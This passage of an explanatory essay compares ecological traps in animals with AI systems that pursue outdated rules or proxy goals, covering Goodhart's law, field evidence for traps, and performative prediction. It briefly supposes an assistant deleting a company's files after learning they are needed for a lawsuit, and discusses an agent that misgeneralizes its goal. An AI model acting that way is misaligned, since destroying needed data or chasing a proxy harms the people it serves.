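The two views also suggest different people to blame, but choosing between them can't settle who is responsible. If the system was aligned until its environment changed, the blame seems to fall on whoever changed the environment or kept the system running afterward. If it was never aligned, the developer released a faulty product. Responsibility depends much more on what each party could have foreseen and prevented. Thieves steal passwords all the time, so a developer who makes a filter that trusts every internal address has done a poor job, even if the filter has worked perfectly so far. If the developer had warned the company about stolen accounts and the company ignored a reported theft, the company would deserve more of the blame.

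### Outdated heuristics and proxy goals

Asking whether a trapped agent was ever aligned conflates two cases. In one, the agent's final objective is sound, but the agent pursues it using a rule of thumb that no longer works. In the other, the objective was always a proxy for what people wanted.

Two doctors might both prescribe a drug that has stopped working because the bacteria have become resistant. One wants to cure patients and hasn't heard about the resistance. The other wants to sell as much of the drug as possible, which also cured patients while the drug worked. Their prescriptions may have been identical for years, but if someone shows them the new evidence, only the first doctor switches drugs.

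Researchers can try the same test on an AI system by giving it accurate information about the change and seeing whether it adjusts. The test is imperfect, since a system that fails to adjust may just be unable to use the information. The agent that followed the wrong guide did poorly on this test, because its observations included its losses and it still kept following the guide.

The doctor who wanted to sell the drug can fairly be described as never aligned, but that description fits poorly for the doctor who wanted to cure patients, whose aims were good throughout but whose information was out of date. A defender of the dispositional view can accept this by counting an agent as aligned if its final objective is sound, but then an aligned agent can do a lot of harm by mistake.

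Many trained systems can't be sorted this way. A small network that maps images to actions may contain nothing that corresponds to a final objective separate from the rule it follows. One can still ask how its behavior would change with better information, but the answer may differ between situations.

### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* also concerns proxies. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the relation between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four variants. The examples below come from that paper, except the one about basketball players, which comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019).

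| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for noise in the score | A team picks basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a range where the familiar relation doesn't hold | Wind speed varies with height in a different way above a certain altitude |
| Causal | Intervening changes the relation | A builder puts up so many windmills that they alter the wind |
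| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

The extremal variant is closest to a trap, because in both cases the agent has left the range in which its proxy worked. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant into two types. In *model insufficiency*, the proxy was always a simplification, but its errors were too small to matter in the familiar range, as when a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. In a *change in regime*, the proxy was right for the familiar range, but a different relation holds outside it. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

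Most traps are still not Goodhart effects under this definition. When managers spray a forest, the link between green leaves and insects breaks because of the spraying, not because the birds seek out the greenest leaves.

Traps with supernormal cues fall in between. Suppose a mayfly can choose among 1,000 ponds and one parking lot, which looks shinier than any pond. If it chooses at random among surfaces that are shiny enough, it has about a one in a thousand chance of landing on the asphalt. If it picks the shiniest, it always lands there. The parking lot is an outside change, but the harm it does depends on how hard the mayfly optimizes. *Embedded Agency* describes the general problem in similar terms: typical options are safe, and optimizing too hard leads away from them.

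*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically when such selection becomes harmful. The proxy is M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, so that very large ones are extremely rare, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge discrepancies are more common than huge successes, then among the options with the highest M, a higher M tends to come with a lower G. The paper also argues that tests before deployment can miss the problem because they leave out the dynamics that deployment sets off.

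### Three hard cases

**A navigation program with an old map** sends a driver toward a bridge that the county demolished last month. Its objective, a quick and safe trip, is still sound, and a new map solves the problem. This is an outdated heuristic, and most people would call the program out of date rather than misaligned.

Now suppose the map is up to date, but children have started playing on a quiet street along the fastest route. The program has that information too, but still sends hundreds of cars down the street because it chooses routes only by how long the trip takes. A newer map won't fix this, because a short trip was only a proxy for a good one. Nobody noticed the difference while the fastest routes bothered no one.

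An assistant follows a standing instruction to delete all of a company's files after 30 days, because storage was expensive when the company wrote the instruction. Storage is now cheap, and the company needs its old files for a lawsuit. Deleting them still follows the instruction exactly but no longer serves its purpose, so whether the assistant is aligned depends on which of the two it is supposed to be aligned to. If it knows about the lawsuit and deletes the files anyway, it has treated the instruction as the goal.

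An assistant that drops any instruction whose purpose it believes has lapsed would be risky, because it will sometimes be wrong and its owner could never rely on it to follow an order. In this case the assistant can stop and ask, which takes little effort, whereas deleted files may be impossible to recover.

The hardest case for both views is an agent trained where two goals always coincided. In training, following the guide meant visiting the spheres in the right order. Shah and colleagues attribute goals to a system only relative to a setting. A system has a goal in a setting if its behavior there can be seen as achieving that goal, and several goals can fit at once. By that standard, the agent had both goals in training and only one after the guide changed.

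A defender of the dispositional view can reply that the agent's real goal was to follow the guide, because its weights already determined what it would do with a bad one. That is plausible for this agent, because the researchers tested it. But the weights also determine what it would do in every other situation, and those behaviors may not fit a single goal. If the agent would follow a bad guide in an open field but ignore it near a wall, then "follow the guide" describes what it did in one test rather than a goal it had all along.

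### Fitness is not something animals aim for

One objection to comparing trapped animals with failing AI systems is that animals don't pursue fitness. A hatchling on a lit beach isn't trying and failing to have as many descendants as possible. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that organisms behave adaptively only because past selection shaped them and present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter. If so, a trapped animal isn't failing at anything it was trying to do, whereas an AI system that misses its designers' goal seems to be.

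But the comparison needs only a standard for judging outcomes, which the agent itself doesn't have to hold. The designers' intentions are also outside the model. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Tooby and Cosmides' account fits a frozen model well. Such a model is useful because past training shaped it and because its present inputs resemble the ones it was trained on.

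The objection does limit the comparison in two ways. First, a hatchling may have no objective beyond its rule, so it makes little sense to ask whether a sound objective lay behind the outdated rule. Second, biologists can at least try to identify a trap by counting surviving young, but people disagree about what an AI system should do, so they may disagree about whether it is in a trap even when they agree on what happened.

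### Who suffers the harm

In an ecological trap, an animal's choice can kill its offspring without hurting the animal itself. This weakens another objection, that a trap harms the animal in it, while a failing AI system mostly harms other people. A mayfly that lays its eggs on asphalt loses the whole clutch, and the ducks at Miquelon Lake lost their ducklings. Biologists count these deaths as a loss of the parent's fitness.

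A trap can help a population while harming individuals. Kolodny and Berger-Tal, in *Good trap, bad trap*, used simulations to study amphibians that breed in man-made pools, such as those that collect storm water. The pools often dry up before the tadpoles can leave, but they also give adults somewhere to live. Kolodny and Berger-Tal suggest that such sites may benefit species that produce many offspring.

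Still, the objection points to a real difference in how the harm gets corrected. Animals that fall for a trap leave fewer descendants, so if the tendency is heritable, selection works against it, though often too slowly to save the population. Harm to other people doesn't by itself change a model's weights. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the system, and have both the power and a reason to change it. A company that pays false invoices loses its own money and will probably fix its invoice filter. A company whose navigation program fills other people's streets with traffic may lose nothing, so the program can go on doing it for years.

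## The evidence for ecological traps and their effect on populations

Counting surviving young is only part of proving that a habitat is an ecological trap. Robertson and Hutto list three things that researchers have to show:

1. The animals prefer one habitat, or like two habitats equally well.
2. Survival or reproduction differs between the habitats.
3. The animals do worse in the habitat they prefer, or in one of those they like equally well, than in another that is available to them.

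### Measuring what animals prefer

Preference is usually the hardest of these to establish. It means how likely an animal is to choose something when other options are also available. Counting the animals in a place does not measure this. Suppose 80 birds nest in a meadow and 20 in the wood beside it. Most of them may prefer the meadow, but the counts would be the same if they all preferred the wood and the 20 strongest had divided it among themselves and chased the others away. Allowing for the size of each habitat doesn't solve the problem, because strong birds can keep others out of a large wood as well as a small one.

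Researchers therefore have to watch animals choose, or look for signs of a real preference. Robertson and Hutto suggest several such signs. Migratory birds choose again every spring, so they probably prefer the habitat that fills first. Dominant animals should hold more than their share of the preferred habitat, and animals that have settled there should keep returning. Numbers should also be steadier there, because it fills up even in years when animals are scarce, while less popular habitat takes the overflow. None of these signs is conclusive alone. For example, the first arrivals may be older birds with different preferences from the rest.

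An experiment that offers an animal both options at once tests its preference more directly, but a cage may not reproduce the rivals and other conditions that influence choices in the wild. Testing a program is easier, since engineers can give it the same choice thousands of times.

### How few studies passed

Robertson and Hutto applied their criteria to 45 papers that claimed to have found a trap or that other researchers had cited as evidence of one. Only eight included a reasonable measure of preference. Eighteen relied on the density of animals or nests. Another five measured how often predators raided artificial nests, which may show where a nest would be in danger but not where a bird would have built one. Measures of fitness were also limited, and only one of the 45 papers estimated both adult survival and reproduction.

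Five papers met all three criteria. Robertson and Hutto consider the evidence strong in only three of them, because the other two had just one study plot per habitat type. They conclude that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both.

The other 40 papers don't show that traps are rare, because many of the researchers had not set out to test for one. In a few cases, the evidence counted against a trap. Goldeneye ducks preferred nest sites near the shore and the forest edge, but researchers detected no harm from this preference.

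Two of the strong studies are experiments on insects that find water by the horizontally polarized light it reflects. Kriska and colleagues (1998) studied mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt and found that some asphalt attracts them strongly because it reflects this light very evenly. Horváth and colleagues (1998) showed that dragonflies prefer crude and waste oil to water, even when suitable water is nearby. Dragonflies that land on the oil get stuck and die. The loss of fitness is easy to show in these cases because the insect loses its whole clutch or its life.

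The third strong study, by Weldon and Haddad (2005), concerns indigo buntings, songbirds that like to nest at forest edges. The researchers cut clearings with different amounts of edge. Older males claimed the clearings with more edge and were more likely to return to them the next year, both signs of preference. But birds in those clearings raised fewer young, presumably because the edges also attracted predators. The study measured preference, which Gates and Gysel's work on forest edges had not done.

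The two weaker studies are also about birds. Chestnut-collared longspurs settled equally early in native grassland and in fields of an introduced plant, but more of their nests failed in the fields. This looks like an equal-preference trap, although finding no difference in arrival dates doesn't prove the birds had no preference. Blackcaps settled first in a plantation of black locust trees, where they lost more nests to predators than in the natural forest nearby.

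### What researchers have found since

The evidence has grown a good deal since 2006. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, reviewed 594 papers and found 43 that clearly demonstrated a trap, affecting 100 species. Their count isn't directly comparable with the earlier count of five because it covers evolutionary traps of every kind, including those involving food or mates. But it leaves out every species whose extinction risk the International Union for Conservation of Nature had not assessed.

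The number of studies has grown, but their scope has not necessarily widened. *Ecological traps* (Hale and Swearer, 2016) reviewed the field and found that most researchers had compared a few neighboring patches of habitat. Such comparisons can show that animals choose poor habitat, but not how those choices affect the whole population.

One of the larger recent studies, *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands* (Courtois, Garant and colleagues, 2021), monitored 400 nest boxes on 40 farms in southern Québec for ten years. The researchers inferred preference from whether swallows laid eggs in a box and how early they started building there. The swallows seemed to prefer farms with many house sparrows, their main rivals for nest boxes, yet their clutches were more likely to fail completely on those farms. Sparrows take over swallows' nests and destroy their eggs.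 People introduced sparrows from Europe in the 1850s, so the swallows' preferences may have evolved among less aggressive rivals.

The way the researchers counted boxes may explain part of this apparent preference, because they left out boxes that other species had occupied. Suppose six pairs of swallows settle on a farm with ten boxes. Without sparrows, the swallows use 60% of the boxes. If sparrows occupy four, the swallows use 100% of the six that are counted, so they seem to prefer that farm even if the sparrows did nothing to attract them.

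The same study includes a real example resembling Robertson and Hutto's imaginary bird that settles among green leaves. The swallows preferred farms with plenty of insects in early May, but insect numbers then only weakly predicted the numbers when the swallows had nestlings to feed. The correlation averaged 0.29 and varied widely from farm to farm. Swallows on farms with more insects in spring didn't produce more young, so the cue seems to have been useless rather than harmful. Courtois and colleagues measured success only until the young left the nest, and differences in later survival could change this conclusion.

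Nest boxes can help create a trap. *Ecological traps: Evidence of a fitness cost in a cavity-nesting bird* (2021) warns that people who put up boxes so that birds will eat forest pests may be luring the birds into forest the pests have already damaged.

Animals can also mislead each other about where to settle. Boström‐Einarsson, Bonin and colleagues (2025), in *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss*, studied a small damselfish on reefs in Papua New Guinea while coral-eating starfish were killing the coral. Adults very rarely lived on dead coral colonies where less than half of the colonies nearby were dead. Where more than three-quarters were dead, the live colonies held more than twice as many fish per square meter as on healthier reefs, and adults occupied dead colonies as often as live ones. Young fish there also settled on dead coral, mostly where an adult already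 lived.

The adults' move may have been sensible, because a dead colony with few fish can be better than a live one with far too many. A young fish that takes an adult as a sign of good habitat may not be making the same trade-off, since some live coral remained nearby. The ducks of Miquelon Lake may have made a similar mistake.

To test the effect of crowding, the researchers put young fish in underwater cages with two colonies, a crowded live one and one that held only two fish. More fish chose the emptier colony as crowding increased. If the emptier colony was alive, most fish were predicted to choose it once the crowded colony held more than about 317 fish per square meter. If it was dead, the threshold was about 412, but the difference between the two thresholds was not statistically significant.

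Boström‐Einarsson and colleagues say their study meets only some of the criteria for a trap. They didn't measure how well fish survived or reproduced on each kind of coral. Adult numbers fell by 54% over the following year, as one would expect if dead coral is worse, but some of the fish may have moved.

### Which traps get noticed

The known traps are probably more severe than the typical trap, because severe traps are easier to detect. A biologist needs very few mayflies to see that eggs laid on asphalt don't hatch, but many nests to detect a small difference in nesting success. If 60% of nests succeed in one habitat and 20% in another, a study with 20 nests in each has about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rates are 60% and 50%, the study needs nearly 400 nests in each habitat for the same chance.

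Small studies also tend to exaggerate the differences they find. With 50 nests in each habitat, a difference must be at least about 19 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 10 points, the study will detect it only when chance makes it look about twice as large. Journals that prefer clear results will publish the exaggerated estimates and leave out many of the accurate ones.

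The choice of species may introduce another bias. Robertson and Blumstein found that about half of the species known to be in traps were threatened with extinction, compared with 12% of bird species and 20% of mammal species. Traps may have helped to endanger them, but biologists also study rare species more closely, so they have more chances to notice a trap. Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge that they can't distinguish these explanations from their figures.

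Some severe traps must also have gone unnoticed, because a trap that wiped out a population before anyone studied it would leave little evidence. Even an ongoing decline can be misleading, because if a trap draws animals away from better habitat, the better habitat may empty while the trap still looks well populated.

### How a small population gets stuck

Individual animals can choose badly without endangering their population. A site that fails this year may do well in most years, and higher adult survival can make up for fewer young. Robertson and Blumstein note that the evidence that traps threaten whole populations comes almost entirely from simulations. They mention two field cases: a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly that died out, and one of the last two populations of a lizard in Israel, where planted trees gave predators places to perch.

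The simulations show how a trap can become more dangerous as a population shrinks. Suppose birds prefer a habitat with 100 territories, where each bird leaves an average of 0.8 birds for the following year, counting itself if it survives. They move to a second habitat, which has plenty of room, only when the first is full. Each bird there leaves an average of 1.2.

| Birds this year | In the preferred habitat | In the better habitat | Birds next year | Change |
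|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 320 | +7% |
| 250 | 100 | 150 | 260 | +4% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 140 | −7% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | −20% |

A population of 300 grows because competition forces most of the birds into the better habitat. If a hard winter kills half of them, the 150 survivors can choose more freely, and two-thirds of them end up in the trap. The population then shrinks until it dies out, leaving the better habitat empty. Biologists call it an *Allee effect* when a population grows more slowly, or shrinks, because it is small.

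Kokko and Sutherland (2001) modeled this feedback more realistically in *Ecological traps in changing environments*. Both habitats have good and bad territories, and each bird compares the best free territory in one with the best in the other. The researchers then lowered breeding success in the better habitat. When the loss was small, it hardly mattered whether the birds noticed, because a large population still spilled over into the other habitat. With a larger loss, the population could settle at either a high or a very low level, and a run of bad years could push it from one to the other. With a still larger loss, birds that kept their old preferences died out whatever their initial numbers, although the landscape could have supported more than half of the original population.

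The researchers also ran simulations over 200 breeding seasons, with a 3% chance each year of a catastrophe that halved survival. After a 35% loss of breeding success in the preferred habitat, more than half of the populations with outdated preferences died out. After a 40% loss, about 90% did. When the birds knew about the change immediately, no populations died out at either level of loss.

Real birds don't have such knowledge, so Kokko and Sutherland tried three more plausible ways for preferences to change:

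- **Natural selection.** Chicks inherited their parents' preferences, so birds that happened to favor the better habitat left more descendants who also favored it. This worked well if preferences varied a lot to begin with. If they varied half as much, many populations died out before the new preference could spread.
- **Learning.** Birds switched habitats after a failed breeding attempt. This helped long-lived species more. If half of the adults die each year, about half of the breeders are always beginners with nothing to learn from, but if only a fifth die, about a fifth are beginners.
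- **Preference for the birthplace.** Birds favored the type of habitat in which they had hatched. This did almost as well as perfect knowledge, and no population died out.

Under the birthplace rule, a habitat that produces more young also produces more birds that prefer it, so preferences shift toward the better habitat without any bird comparing the two. But the rule doesn't always lead animals to the best habitat. Common loons in Wisconsin choose lakes like the one where they hatched, even though large lakes with a high pH produce more and healthier young.

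### Ruined habitat and false habitat

How a trap forms also affects a population's chances of survival. As noted earlier, Fletcher and colleagues compared a trap made by ruining the best habitat with one made by adding a false copy of it. Their numbers help explain why ruining habitat caused more extinctions.

In their model, 60% of adults and 30% of young birds survive each year in every habitat, but the number of young per adult differs. It is 1.57 in the best habitat, 1.40 in the moderate one and 0.78 in the trap. The yearly growth rates are therefore

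- best habitat: 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.57 ≈ 1.07
- moderate habitat: 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.40 = 1.02
- trap: 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.78 ≈ 0.83

A growth rate of 1 means that numbers stay the same. When the best habitat becomes the trap, only birds in the moderate habitat can make up for the losses, and their numbers grow by just 2% a year. The population shrinks if more than about 11% of the birds settle in the trap, because 0.02 / (1.02 − 0.83) ≈ 0.11. When the trap is a false copy, the best habitat is still available, and if all the other birds lived there, the population could withstand having about 29% in the trap, because 0.07 / (1.07 − 0.83) ≈ 0.29.

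Birds can easily exceed both limits if their preference is strong. In the model, preference ranges from 0.5 (none) to 1 (a bird always picks the favored type). With a preference of 0.9, a trap that makes up only a tenth of the free habitat attracts half of the birds looking for a territory, at least until it starts to fill up.

The gap in extinctions narrowed when Fletcher and colleagues adjusted the quality of the ruined habitat so that the two landscapes had the same average quality. A statistic that measures the influence of the type of trap then fell from about 2,900 to about 200, while the same statistic for the birds' initial preference rose from about 3,700 to 4,800. Most of the original difference therefore seems to have come from the loss of good habitat. Some of it remained, probably because a preference for the false copy also leads some birds to the good habitat it resembles,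 while a preference for ruined habitat leads them only to ruined habitat.

Some populations in the model escaped, meaning that they survived and the average bird stopped preferring the trap. Each chick inherits its parent's preference with a random deviation. If there is no deviation, selection can act only on the differences that already exist. A moderate deviation produces some chicks in every generation that prefer the trap less than their parents did, and these chicks leave more descendants. The size of the deviation and the strength of the initial preference were among the strongest influences on whether a population died out, escaped or stayed trapped.

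Other populations survived without escaping the trap. This was more common with false habitat, where selection against the old preference was weaker because the preference still benefited birds that found real habitat. Such populations help explain why trapped animals can persist for a long time, although *When Good Animals Love Bad Habitats* had concluded from earlier theory that a trap would usually drive a local population to extinction. Surviving populations were still smaller than they would have been without the trap, which made them more vulnerable to chance events.

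### Traps across a whole landscape

A model with two or three types of habitat leaves out distance. In *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015) modeled metapopulations, which are sets of local populations linked by animals that move between them. Their landscapes had 3 to 50 patches that differed in size, quality and location. They compared each landscape with and without traps, and kept 2,688 cases in which the metapopulation would not have declined without traps. In the median case, traps reduced the metapopulation's growth rate by about 45%.

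The damage was greatest when traps were very attractive, greatly reduced survival or reproduction, and made up a large share of the habitat. An earlier model had suggested that songbird populations would disappear once traps exceeded about 30% of the habitat, but Hale and colleagues found no such threshold in their landscapes, where the harm increased with the share of traps.

Animals that traveled farther tended to suffer more, because they came across more traps and fewer of their young stayed in the good patches where they were born. Conservationists usually expect mobility to help, because mobile animals can recolonize patches where a local population has died out. Species with high survival and many offspring also lost more, because they had more to lose, though they may be better able to withstand the loss.

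The results for the birthplace rule were less encouraging than in Kokko and Sutherland's model. A preference for familiar habitat usually weakened the effect of traps, but in some landscapes it made the effect worse. Animals raised in poor habitat may look for similar habitat, and Hale and colleagues suggest that this could help a trap to form.

In a few landscapes, the metapopulation grew faster with traps than without them. This happened mainly when an attractive trap did little harm and lay in the middle of the landscape, where animals could use it as a stepping stone between good patches they would otherwise rarely have reached. When Hale and colleagues ran more simulations with mobile animals, good habitat, and a few attractive but nearly harmless traps, such benefits were 19 times as likely.

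## How success can prepare a later failure

Some animals get into a trap only after years of doing well. People brought a new plant to a meadow in Nevada, and a population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies benefited from it for more than two decades. The population came to depend on that plant and died out when people changed the meadow again.

*Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) describes an isolated butterfly population at Schneider's Meadow in Carson City. Its caterpillars traditionally fed on *Collinsia*, a small native annual. Cattle ranching then introduced a European weed, the plantain *Plantago lanceolata*.

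The longer a female caterpillar feeds in spring, the more eggs she can lay as a butterfly, but the later she lays them. *Collinsia* withers soon afterward, so many of the young caterpillars on it starved. Plantain stayed green until the caterpillars had finished feeding for the year. In 1982, 24% of the insects on plantain survived from egg to the second caterpillar stage, compared with 4% on *Collinsia*, although caterpillars grew about 18% more slowly on plantain.

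The butterflies could use plantain from the start. Caterpillars from a nearby population that had never encountered it survived on it as well as local ones did. But at first few females preferred to lay eggs on it. In populations without plantain, about a fifth of females accepted both plants equally and none preferred plantain. At Schneider's Meadow, about 7% preferred it in 1982, about half did in 1990, and every female tested did by 2005. The change was inherited. When the researchers raised caterpillars on *Collinsia* in the laboratory, the offspring of butterflies caught in 1990 preferred plantain more than the offspring of those caught in 1983.

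In 1993 the researchers warned that the butterflies might come to depend on a way of managing land that people could abandon faster than the butterflies could evolve. The meadow changed hands in 2005 and the cattle left. By March 2007, tall grass had enclosed 96% of the plantains. The researchers later found that the spots where the butterflies would lay their eggs were 13.4°C warmer than the surrounding air on plantains in the open, but only 6.0°C warmer on plantains enclosed by grass. Searches in 2008, 2009, 2010 and 2012 found no butterflies.

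Singer and Parmesan blame the cooling, but they infer this from what happened to other warmth-loving butterflies when grazing stopped. The grass also made the plantains hard to find. Either way, the bad conditions were brief. By 2008 grass enclosed only 19% of the plantains, so the population might have recovered from even a few survivors. Butterflies recolonized the meadow in 2013–14, probably from a population almost 38 kilometers away that had boomed after a fire. An exhaustive search in 2014 found nine groups of caterpillars, all on *Collinsia*.

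### How selection removed the fallback

Until 2005, when plantain offered better survival, the population's preferences were changing. After that they stayed the same while the meadow changed. Singer and Parmesan call the whole sequence an "eco-evolutionary trap" and argue that it doesn't fit the published definitions, because the new plant was good for the butterflies at first. But the last two years look like an ordinary severe trap, because the butterflies preferred a plant that had become bad for them while a better one, *Collinsia*, was still available. Grass had enclosed only about a tenth of the *Collinsia*.

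Evolution led these animals into the trap, though it can also help animals escape one. A taste for *Collinsia* was a disadvantage in the grazed meadow, so selection worked against it. Suppose a female that lays only on plantain leaves 1.5 daughters on average, and one that lays a fifth of her eggs on *Collinsia* leaves 1.4. After 23 generations, one for each year from 1982 to 2005, this small difference gives the plantain-only line almost five times as many descendants. If every egg on plantain then dies, only the line that also laid on *Collinsia* survives.

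Singer and Parmesan think that the real population would probably have survived if it had kept using both plants. They also point out that plantain may have saved it earlier. After a record frost in January 1988, they found just four groups of eggs or caterpillars in 20,000 square meters, compared with 34 groups in 70 square meters in 1982. The few that remained were in a small, sheltered area without *Collinsia*. A population that used only *Collinsia* might have died out then. This isn't certain, because the survivors may have grown up on *Collinsia* and come to the sheltered area for nectar.

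At Rabbit Meadow in California, the same species was able to return to its old food plant after adopting a new one. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* (Singer and Parmesan, 2019) describes how logging killed the butterflies' usual food plant in some patches, while the loggers' fires allowed another species of *Collinsia* to live longer there. Butterflies moved into the clearings, did better than those in the forest, and began to evolve a preference for *Collinsia*. Weather-related disasters then struck the clearings in 1989, 1990 and 1992. The butterflies in the unlogged patches escaped because they were still using the old plant, and the population as a whole went back to it. Selection had continued to favor the old plant in those patches, so the butterflies never lost their preference for it.

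A fallback can also disappear from the landscape. In *Plant Pathogen Invasion Modifies the Eco-Evolutionary Host Plant Interactions*, Severns and Guzman-Martinez (2021) studied Taylor's checkerspot, an endangered relative of the Nevada butterflies. Six of its eight remaining populations depend on the same plantain. Since the mid-2000s, a plant disease from Europe has been killing plantain leaves in winter, when the caterpillars need them. The only native plant that can feed the caterpillars then is rare where they live.

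### A preference that did not evolve

At Schneider's Meadow, selection changed the butterflies' preference, and a change in land use then made the new preference harmful. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) tried to breed spider mites in the laboratory that preferred either tomato or cucumber plants. A trap formed when the mites' abilities changed but their preference stayed the same.

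They set up twelve populations from mites bred on tomato. In each of ten generations, they placed 100 females from each population between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf and waited a day. In four populations they let only the females on tomato breed, and in another four only those on cucumber. In the last four they alternated between the two. They raised every new generation on tomato.

The mites' preference for cucumber did not change noticeably in any group, even in the populations where only tomato-choosers had bred for ten generations. At the start, females had about as many young on cucumber as on tomato, but by the end they had more on tomato, so the preference had become harmful. Mortier and Bonte suspect that chance genetic changes made the mites worse at living on cucumber, while life on tomato kept selecting for mites that did well there. The starting comparison used the offspring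 of only eight females, so it could have missed a small difference.

Mortier and Bonte explain that the way animals choose habitat determines whether their choice can create a trap. An inherited preference for a particular cue can create a lasting trap because experience doesn't correct it. A preference for familiar habitat can also create a trap, but it tends to fade, for the same reason that birds favoring their birthplace did well in Kokko and Sutherland's model. Animals that compare how well they do in each habitat avoid traps as long as the comparison is accurate.

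The mites' choice depended partly on experience, since those raised on cucumber chose it more often. It probably also depended on an inherited preference. The Nevada butterflies' preference was inherited, and earlier experiments suggested that experience did not affect it. A butterfly also cannot compare how her caterpillars do on each plant.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A widely used AI system can change its own environment, whereas the butterflies at Schneider's Meadow did not make the cattle leave. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

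Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that result from using the model, and L(θ, D) for its average error on data D. Perdomo and colleagues define two standards that a model can meet:

- **Performatively stable:** θₛ minimizes L(θ, D(θₛ)). No other model would do better on the data that this model produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model back.
- **Performatively optimal:** θₒ minimizes L(θ, D(θ)). No other model has a smaller error on the data that it would itself produce.

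Their biased-coin example shows the difference if we recast it as a story about loans. A bank has two groups of borrowers of equal size. Its model predicts that a share 0.5 + θ of group A and 0.5 − θ of group B will repay. The predictions affect interest rates, so the shares that actually repay are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

| Model | Predicted repayment (A / B) | Actual repayment (A / B) | Average squared error |
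|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the bank used predictions | 70% / 30% | 74% / 26% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83% / 17% | 77% / 23% | 0.183 |

If the bank keeps retraining, its prediction for group A goes from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and settles at 75%, at which point the model is right about both groups. The optimal model is wrong about both by almost seven percentage points, yet its average error is smaller. Its exaggerated predictions push the groups' repayment rates further apart, and individual borrowers are easier to predict when nearly everyone in a group does the same thing. "Optimal" refers only to the size of the errors. Group B repays less often under the optimal model than under either of the others.

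Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model when the error function is suitably curved and the data respond only weakly to the model, but that it can fail to settle if any of their conditions is missing. Even a stable model can be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining leads to the model with the largest error on its own data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that stability is much easier to check than optimality. Developers can test for stability using data from one model, but to confirm that a model is optimal, they need to know what data every other model would have produced.

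A model can also look accurate because it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. It treats only those a model predicts will live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose that, when everyone was treated, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumors and 40% of those with fast-growing tumors survived six months. If only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumors survive that long without treatment, the model separates the two groups better than before, because the patients it ranked lower now die sooner.

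Retraining can make this worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses a machine that oxygenates the blood to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance for one group of patients, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients, and nobody finds out whether better machines could now save them.

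A model that helps patients can look inaccurate for a similar reason. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' examples, a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall dangerously and triggers an alert. Doctors give fluids and prevent the fall, so the alert looks like a false alarm. If developers retrain the model on such records without accounting for the treatment, it may learn to rate similar patients as low-risk.

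*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma because hospitals had been treating them more aggressively. If doctors had relied on the model and treated these patients less, they would have taken away the care that had kept the risk low.

Recent theory is more encouraging about whether retraining will spiral out of control. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and shows the videos with high predictions more prominently. Part of the watch time reflects a video's quality, *q*, and part reflects the platform's own last prediction, *f*ₜ. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions gives

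*f*ₜ₊₁ = (α*q* + β*f*ₜ) / (1 + δ),

where α is the strength of quality's effect and β the strength of the prediction's effect. If β is 2 and there is no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of 2, they settle at α*q*, so the ranking reflects quality even though the platform's influence is strong. Hardt applies similar reasoning to language models trained on a mixture of real text and text that models wrote, and finds conditions under which such training remains stable.

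The ranking can still go wrong if prominence helps some videos more than others. Suppose α is 1 and there is no penalty. Hardt's formula then gives each video a long-run prediction of *q* / (1 − β). A video with a quality of 1 and a β of 0.5 has a long-run prediction of 2, while one with a quality of 0.8 and a β of 0.8 has a prediction of 4. The worse video ranks higher because showing it to people has a larger effect on how much they watch it.

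### Better scores from easier users

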